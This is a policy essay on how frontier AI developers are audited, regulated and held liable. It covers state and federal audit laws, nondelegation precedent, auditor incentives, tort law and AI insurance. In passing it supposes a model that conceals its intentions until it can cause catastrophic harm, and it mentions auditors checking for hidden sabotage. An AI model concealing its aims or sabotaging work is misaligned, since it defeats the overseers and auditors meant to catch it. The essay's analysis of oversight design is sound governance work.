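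*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (Ramos) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry covers auditors in general, while an IVO designation is meant to show special expertise in assessing risk. Neither law requires a developer to arrange an audit.

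### Required audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, and has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must include any material departures from the law, an assessment of the company's internal controls, and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

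A developer that withholds necessary records from its auditor would be breaking the Illinois law, which removes one weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear whether the right to "materials" includes interviews with staff, the subject of the dispute over Apollo's access to OpenAI. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and no state body has to approve the auditor. A developer could solve part of this problem by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit.

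An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises, so a company that promised little can pass. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would address this by adding a second kind of check for the largest developers. Large frontier developers would undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. "Very large" developers would also undergo continuing assessments by federally licensed IVOs, which would judge whether their frameworks are good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. For example, a company's framework might let it release a model that can attack power stations, provided it warns its customers. The company could pass the compliance audit by sending the warning, but it should fail the IVO's assessment.

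Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, because it licenses assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom praises it for holding developers and their assessors to one public standard, and for letting the government revoke an assessor's licence if its work fails in practice. Both organisations have reasons to like the model, since Ball held fellowships at each of them and Fathom hoped to become a certifier under California's original bill. Their argument is still sound up to a point, but "adequate" is a vague standard, and much will depend on what the licensing agency accepts as proof.

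The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs, and would have given the IVOs access to a developer's staff and unredacted records. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced.

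| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who approves the auditor? | What does the auditor judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | A government licensing agency | Whether the developer achieves the government's required outcomes |
| Ball's proposal | No, but members gain a safe harbour | A government commission | Whether the developer meets the private regulator's standards |
| California's SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | The risks of a system, if a developer hires an IVO |
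| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | The law requires no state approval | Whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if large enough | The federal government licenses IVOs for the largest developers | Compliance and, for the largest developers, whether the framework is adequate |

### What would happen to state audits

The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause would block state duties like the Illinois audit. If the bill displaced the audit, Illinois's attorney general would no longer receive an annual report on each developer. SB 813 and AB 1405 would be more likely to survive, because SB 813 imposes no duty on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. But developers would have little reason to hire a California IVO if they already had to hire a federal one.

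If Congress blocked the state audits immediately but the Commerce Department took two years to license the first IVOs, the largest developers would face fewer outside checks in the meantime.

If the federal duties were only a minimum, as one of the sponsors has since proposed, Illinois could keep its audit and require more than federal law does, such as a fuller public report. A developer might face two audits, but it could avoid much of the extra cost if Illinois and the federal government accepted the same report. Federal law would still override any state requirement that contradicted it.

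A floor is safer if the federal government might enforce its own law badly, because Illinois could keep requiring its own audits. Under the original clause, an administration that licensed lenient IVOs, or delayed licensing any, would weaken audits across the whole country.

### When private power goes too far

A federal scheme also has to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on giving governmental power to private bodies. The main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions representing most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. A small mine had to obey hours that its larger competitors had chosen. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers' interests were opposed to those of the people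 bound by the rules.

Congress kept the private boards in its next coal law but limited them to proposing prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Private bodies can therefore do much of the work of regulation as long as a public agency makes the final decision.

Which bodies count as private is not always obvious. A 2008 law let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write punctuality standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks it uses. The freight companies sued, but in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. The government owns most of its stock, and the president appoints most of its board. Even so, an appeals court initially ruled in 2016 that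 the law violated due process, because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules it was helping to write. A public AI standards body run by the leading developers could fail for the same reason.

The disputes over horse racing are the closest guide to an AI scheme. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. At first the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit) struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the authority's policy choices. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the revised rule-making process but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, because it could still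 investigate people, search their premises and punish them before the FTC became involved. Two other appeals courts upheld the revised law.

An appeals court in Washington, D.C., raised a similar concern in 2024 about FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers. FINRA wanted to expel a firm called Alpine Securities, which would have put the firm out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. In a preliminary ruling, the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until after that review, but did not forbid FINRA's other work.

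In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Phone companies pay into the fund, and a private company estimates how much money the fund needs. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three because the Federal Communications Commission sets the payments and the private company only advises it. Three days later, the Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's ruling on horse racing and an opposing ruling, and told the lower courts to reconsider both. It did not decide how much enforcement a private body may carry out before an agency reviews it.

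### What a federal AI scheme would need

These cases suggest four conditions for a scheme that could survive a challenge:

- Congress states the goal clearly enough to guide the agency and the private bodies.
- The agency can reject or change a private body's rules before they bind a developer.
- The agency reviews a fine or a ban on release before it takes effect.
- No developer controls a body that makes decisions about its rivals.

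An ordinary audit easily meets these requirements. Federal law has long required public companies to hire private accountants, who report on a company's books but cannot punish it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could likewise report that a developer's framework was inadequate and leave the Commerce Department to decide what to do. A law that banned any release without an IVO's approval would be riskier, because a private company would hold a veto. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would need similar supervision before they could collect fines.

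Ball's proposal has a different weakness. Developers join voluntarily, so they have little ground to complain about their regulator's power, but the hospital in the earlier example would lose its right to sue because of a private body's certificate, without having agreed to anything. Ball also deliberately denies his commission broad rule-making power, although the first horse racing law failed in the Fifth Circuit because the government lacked the power to change private rules. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting the commission amend the regulators' standards, but that would bring the scheme closer to the central regulator Ball wants to avoid.

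Public review also takes time and staff. An agency that must approve a private body's most important decisions needs people who understand them, or it will approve whatever it receives. In the horse racing cases, the judges looked mainly at what powers the FTC had, not at how well it used them. A scheme could therefore be constitutional and still leave the real decisions to private assessors. In an emergency, a dangerous model may do its damage before an agency finishes reviewing an IVO's report, so the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary issue the emergency order directly.

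The Constitution's rule that Congress must make federal law does not stop a state legislature from sharing its own power, although federal due process still applies. State constitutions add their own restrictions, and some are stricter than the federal doctrine. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the state's grant of power to a private foundation that charged cotton growers for its work killing boll weevils, an insect pest. The court considered eight factors, including whether the state could review the foundation's actions and whether its members had a personal financial interest. SB 813 should raise few such problems because an IVO cannot order anyone to do anything. A state law that let private regulators fine developers or cancel victims' claims would be harder to defend.

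## What keeps an auditor honest when the audited company pays?

California's SB 813 lets a developer pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops the developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

### The cost of an honest report

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client worth $10 million in future fees. If it reports the problem, there is a 50 per cent chance that the client will leave, so honesty costs $5 million on average. If it issues a clean report instead, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will discover the truth and the auditor will have to pay a penalty, P. Honesty pays only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the expected loss:

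0.05 × P ≥ 0.5 × $10 million, so P ≥ $100 million.

The penalty has to be ten times the value of the client, and many auditors could not pay it. An auditor with $20 million in assets can lose at most that much, so the chance of discovery would have to reach 25 per cent for the penalty to deter it.

The threat of losing a licence can have the same effect. If the auditor had ten such clients, disqualification would cost it $100 million, which is just enough. But the United States has only about five leading frontier developers, so an auditor serving all of them would lose $50 million, and one with a single client would lose $10 million. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* says that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but also make each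 evaluator more dependent on one client.

Now suppose a public body assigns the auditor at random and the client cannot dismiss it. The chance of losing the client over an honest report falls from 50 per cent to zero, and any penalty for a false report then makes honesty the better choice. A client might still reward a friendly auditor in other ways, such as with consulting work, so somebody has to keep checking for such rewards.

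### An experiment with 473 factories

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such a change in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

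Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not examine the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

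The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them worked under a new system:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
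- **Checking.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect checks. According to a summary of the study, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59 per cent. They reported that 73 per cent were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

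Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Even if that is true, their bias still changes with who chooses and pays them.

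Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because factories released less into the water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what a factory did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where they exceeded it by less than half.

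The study cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But some false reporting continued, and two years may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the colleges that checked them.

### Fewer clients and fewer auditors

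Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and most could do each other's work. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. A lottery might send SecureBio, which studies biological risks, to look for hidden sabotage. The Gujarat rule is useful because it stops clients from choosing their auditors. An independent body could do the same by matching auditors to developers by expertise and appointing them for fixed terms of several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

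A central pool would be easier to set up for AI than for factories, because so few companies would have to pay into it. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the pool would have $100 million to spend on audits, and no developer could cut off an auditor's income over one bad report.

Checking auditors by repeating their work is harder to apply to AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and expect similar numbers. A second team can repeat a test of a model's hacking ability if the developer has kept that exact version and gives the team the same access. But an auditor's conclusion that the risk of sabotage is very low depends on judgement, and two honest teams may disagree. A bonus for matching the second team's conclusion could then penalise the better auditor. A re-audit should therefore repeat the measurable tests and check whether the first auditor examined the records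 it claims to have examined. Government testing institutes could do some of this work without depending on developers for business.

The experiment also depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down. No American agency clearly has that power over a frontier model, so more accurate AI audits might have less effect than more accurate pollution audits did.

### Four failures and their repairs

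Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it challenged the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. Congress responded with a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors' work and can fine or bar them. The law also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave independent directors, rather than executives, the job of hiring auditors. But companies still pay their auditors, and Congress rejected a proposal to make companies change audit firms regularly.

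Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid the fees. A federal inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts explain some of the downgrades, but there is also evidence that who pays affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some securities. The final law instead required closer supervision and a study of the idea, and issuers continued to choose their own agencies.

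The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that the company paid, had approved its quality system for more than a decade when French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The certifier had checked documents and procedures on visits it announced in advance, which gave the company time to hide the evidence. European rules now require surprise visits and tests of product samples, and public authorities supervise certifiers more closely. An auditor that announces its visits could miss a fraud even if it has no wish to please its client, and an AI auditor that relies on records the developer selects has the same weakness.

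The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised some of Boeing's own employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing did not fully explain to the FAA how powerful a new flight-control system had become, and the system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. House investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with their work.

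Under all of these reforms, the company still paid for its own examination. The reforms mostly added a public supervisor and limited what else the examiner could do for the client. When Duflo and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed an outside auditor's incentives.

### What should government reward?

A government that supervises private regulators could also pay them for good work, but it might reward the wrong thing. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Its model is evolutionary, like Han and colleagues' model of voluntary promises, but adds private regulators. The regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of catching unsafe behaviour, and companies can adapt to how thorough the regulators are.

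Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards every regulator except those it finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With a bounty for each unsafe company caught, the government would pay only for results. But a thorough regulator would earn nothing if its thoroughness led companies to behave safely.

An example shows the difference, though its numbers are not from their model. Suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator an extra $2 million a year, superficial inspection misses everything, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is thorough.

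| | Thorough regulator | Superficial regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of $10 million per catch | Catches nobody and loses $2 million | Catches nobody and breaks even |
| Vigilant reward of $5 million, if government discovers half of all failures | Earns $3 million after costs | Earns $2.5 million on average |

The vigilant reward works here only if the government discovers more than 40 per cent of failures. Raising the reward to $20 million would lower that threshold to 10 per cent but cost taxpayers four times as much for each thorough regulator. Either way, the government needs expert staff who can recognise a missed danger.

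The Gujarat bonus was closer to a vigilant reward than to a bounty. An auditor could earn the full amount by accurately reporting that a plant was clean, so the bonus gave it no reason to invent violations or hope for polluting clients.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, though it thinks in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

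Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt a business that Accenture is trying to build.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the evaluation deal that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not:

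- belong to a frontier AI company or be governed by one
- have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares Accenture's joint business group with the condition on commercial business. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition. The arrangement also resembles the one at Enron, where the auditor risked losing other work for the company.

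Accenture's size partly protects it from pressure by Anthropic. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract far more easily than a small evaluator could. It also does not depend on Claude alone, because it has a similar partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). But that partnership creates another conflict, because Accenture now has a commercial interest in two rivals and would be poorly placed to compare them.

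Faculty may still do good work. It has tested models for other leading AI companies, and a bank or hospital that uses Claude could learn something from its findings. The conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else repeat Faculty's most reassuring tests.

### Independence without fees

METR relies on philanthropic donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, so it loses no fees if it publishes an adverse report. AFP reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties deserve disclosure, though METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's safety arguments more than once.

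Access is a more persistent source of pressure. METR cannot study an unreleased model unless a developer invites it back, so a hostile report could jeopardize its future access even when the developer doesn't pay it. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell from such a disclosure whether Anthropic corrected facts or softened a conclusion.

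Philanthropy may also be too small or unreliable to support audits of every large developer. A donor can give without wanting a favourable result, but it can also stop giving and may have its own views about AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

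### Auditors who ask for rules

Some auditors want governments or industry bodies to set stricter rules for them. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, wants the signatories of the White House Accord to fill the accord's gaps on auditors' qualifications and independence (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her example of a conflict of interest is an evaluator judging controls it helped design. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review.

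In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit company, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, because auditors there were selling reports for less than an honest audit cost.

Both companies could profit from the rules they want. Requiring accreditation would bring business to firms that already have it and might exclude a small research group that understands the models better. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper behind the four assurance levels, warrants similar caution because Brundage and colleagues include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, which all have a stake in how the field develops. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but someone who does not sell audits should decide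 which qualifications are necessary.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it changes the auditor's choice | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The client cannot withhold payment after a bad report | The client can still replace the auditor unless someone else chooses |
| Assignment by a third body | The auditor does not lose the client by being honest | The assigning body needs expertise and its own protection from the developers |
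| Rotation | The auditor has less future business to protect | Few replacements exist, and each needs time to learn the systems |
| Re-audits | A false report is more likely to come to light | The second team needs the same access, and some findings are matters of judgement |
| Liability | A false report costs more | A small auditor cannot pay a large award and may refuse risky work |
| Duty to publish | More people can find mistakes, and the client cannot bury the report | Secrecy may hide the evidence, and a public failure gives the client more reason to seek a lenient auditor |

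Assigning auditors deserves priority because it addresses the cause of the problem, but it needs support from some of the other measures. Duflo and colleagues point out that an assigned auditor still cannot do the work if its fee is too low. Higher pay without checks is no better, since an auditor could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the client. Rotation looks weakest by itself, because Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and its auditors still filed false reports.

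A duty to publish would change current practice, because some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one of them. The public summaries that Illinois will require could still leave out the most important weakness, so auditors should be able to say publicly whether a summary is fair.

Combining remedies could make the necessary penalty affordable. Suppose a third body appoints the auditor for a fixed term, which cuts the chance of losing the $10 million client over an honest report from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Some risk remains because the developer might still lobby against a second term. Suppose also that re-audits raise the chance of catching a false report from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. The auditor's expected loss from an honest report falls to $1 million, and the penalty needed to deter a false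 one falls from $100 million to $4 million.

Without waiting for Congress, developers could pay into a trust whose independent trustees appoint the auditors. The trust would need several years of funding in advance; otherwise, a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad report. A state could also make the payments compulsory. According to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said in December that his colleagues were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. They also want to avoid expanding government. A trust would help with that, though a public official would still have to make sure the trustees were independent.

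## Can insurance, liability and customers enforce safety?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, and the developer can still release it. Without a regulator to stop it, the developer will hold back only if it expects the release to cost more than it earns. Courts can impose that cost by awarding damages, and insurers through the price and terms of their policies. Customers, cloud providers and investors can refuse to do business with the company.

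### What a victim has to prove

Tort law already applies to AI developers, mainly through negligence. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the harm. It might win by showing that the developer left out a safeguard its rivals use. Under strict liability, the hospital would need to prove only that the model caused the harm, however careful the developer had been.

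Courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Strict liability would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside the AI company, because they would not have to prove negligence.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the standard for liability. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. Developers earn only part of the value their models create, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold useful abilities such as medical diagnosis.

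Negligence cases can also reveal how a company behaves. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google product. If families did not have to prove carelessness, they would have less reason to look for such evidence.

But negligence law leaves some victims with no claim. If a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company may still spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan says tort law currently offers no redress for these costs, which could matter after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He wants courts to recognise a duty to prevent AI agents from doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. A jury could then infer carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone. California removed another obstacle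 in 2025 by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

### Do courts act too late?

A court can order compensation for the hospital only after the attack, but a developer that expects to pay for such attacks has a reason to prevent them. If a $2 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million judgment from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves the developer an average of $4 million a year in judgments. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer should install it before anyone is hurt.

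For this reason, Weil (2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His paper, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, responds to Ramakrishnan and other scholars.

Lawsuits over chatbots provide some evidence for Weil's side. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's claim that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, before any court had ordered it to pay. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle the mother's case and four others. Regulators and legislators were also pressing Character.AI, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason it changed its product.

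Liability can also make a company less willing to look for danger, because a worrying test result may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI, where developers have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone after failing to hire independent evaluators, and could make its directors personally liable for that failure after a catastrophe. He still concludes that the law must require companies to investigate risks before anyone is harmed.

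### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. If a company has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the company can pay only $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of the expected harm. It has little financial reason to spend more than that each year on removing the danger.

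In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected harm, first for society and then for the developer under strict liability.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
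| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. A negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it, since that would cost it $50 million instead of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save $140 million on average by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence works better here, but it does not produce the safest choice.

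A company that already faces a ruinous claim may behave even worse, because it has little left to lose and may race harder in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks limited assets are a smaller problem than competition and overconfidence. He notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment, though several start-ups probably could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most insurance any company can buy, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Even the largest developers might then be unable to pay.

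### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He would combine strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. He would also make greater use of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If a model caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the accident and the larger risk it had taken.

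In the trillion-dollar example, the developer ignores $950 million of the $1 billion expected loss. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance each year of a small accident that reveals the same danger. If a court would award $9.5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would expect to pay an average of $950 million a year, so it would take the whole risk into account.

If the small accident had only a 1 per cent chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer has. The scheme can close the gap in this example only if the small accident has at least about a 2 per cent chance each year. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his approach deters only large incidents that are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A model that concealed its intentions until it could do enormous damage might give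 no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages on how closely the two risks are correlated.

Courts may not allow such awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. If the small accident did $10 million in damage, the $9.5 billion award would be 950 times the compensation. Trout raises the same constitutional problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) and adds that such damages would send companies a confusing signal. Juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Trout would rather have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk, but that requires a government willing to act.

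### How an insurer can reward safety

An insurer has money at stake, so it has reason to find out how risky a customer is. Before selling a policy, it examines the company's safeguards as part of a process called underwriting. It can refuse cover, exclude certain losses, or require the company to pay the first part of any claim. It can also charge careful companies less. On a $50 million policy, a monitoring system that cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year. If the insurer passes on $400,000 as a discount, a $300,000 system pays for itself.

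Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Insurance improves safety only if insurers reduce risk by more than this effect, known as moral hazard, increases it. Trout describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that underpriced their policies to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

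Frontier AI risks are difficult to price because the worst losses are rare and have no precedent. Motor insurers can learn from millions of accidents, while AI insurers have few serious claims to study, and developers may replace the models involved before insurers learn much from them.

Many customers may also have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $100 million, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If every customer uses the same AI model, a single flaw could affect them all. The average loss might still be $100 million a year, but it could come from a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion at once.

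Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in *The coverage gap* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from a failure in a widely used model.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most business insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. Aon says more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall into this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Insurers are now trying to clarify their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest clause excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New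 AI Coverage Fight*.

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, so the requests do not show how many customers have lost cover. But Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that interest was still growing in August. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend that clients use other insurers if an insurer imposed them. Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance, but its threat could still influence insurers that depend on it for business.

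An insurance exclusion for AI losses can encourage caution, because a hospital that has to bear those losses itself may choose its software more carefully. But a blanket exclusion does not reward a developer for better safeguards, since it applies to even the safest product.

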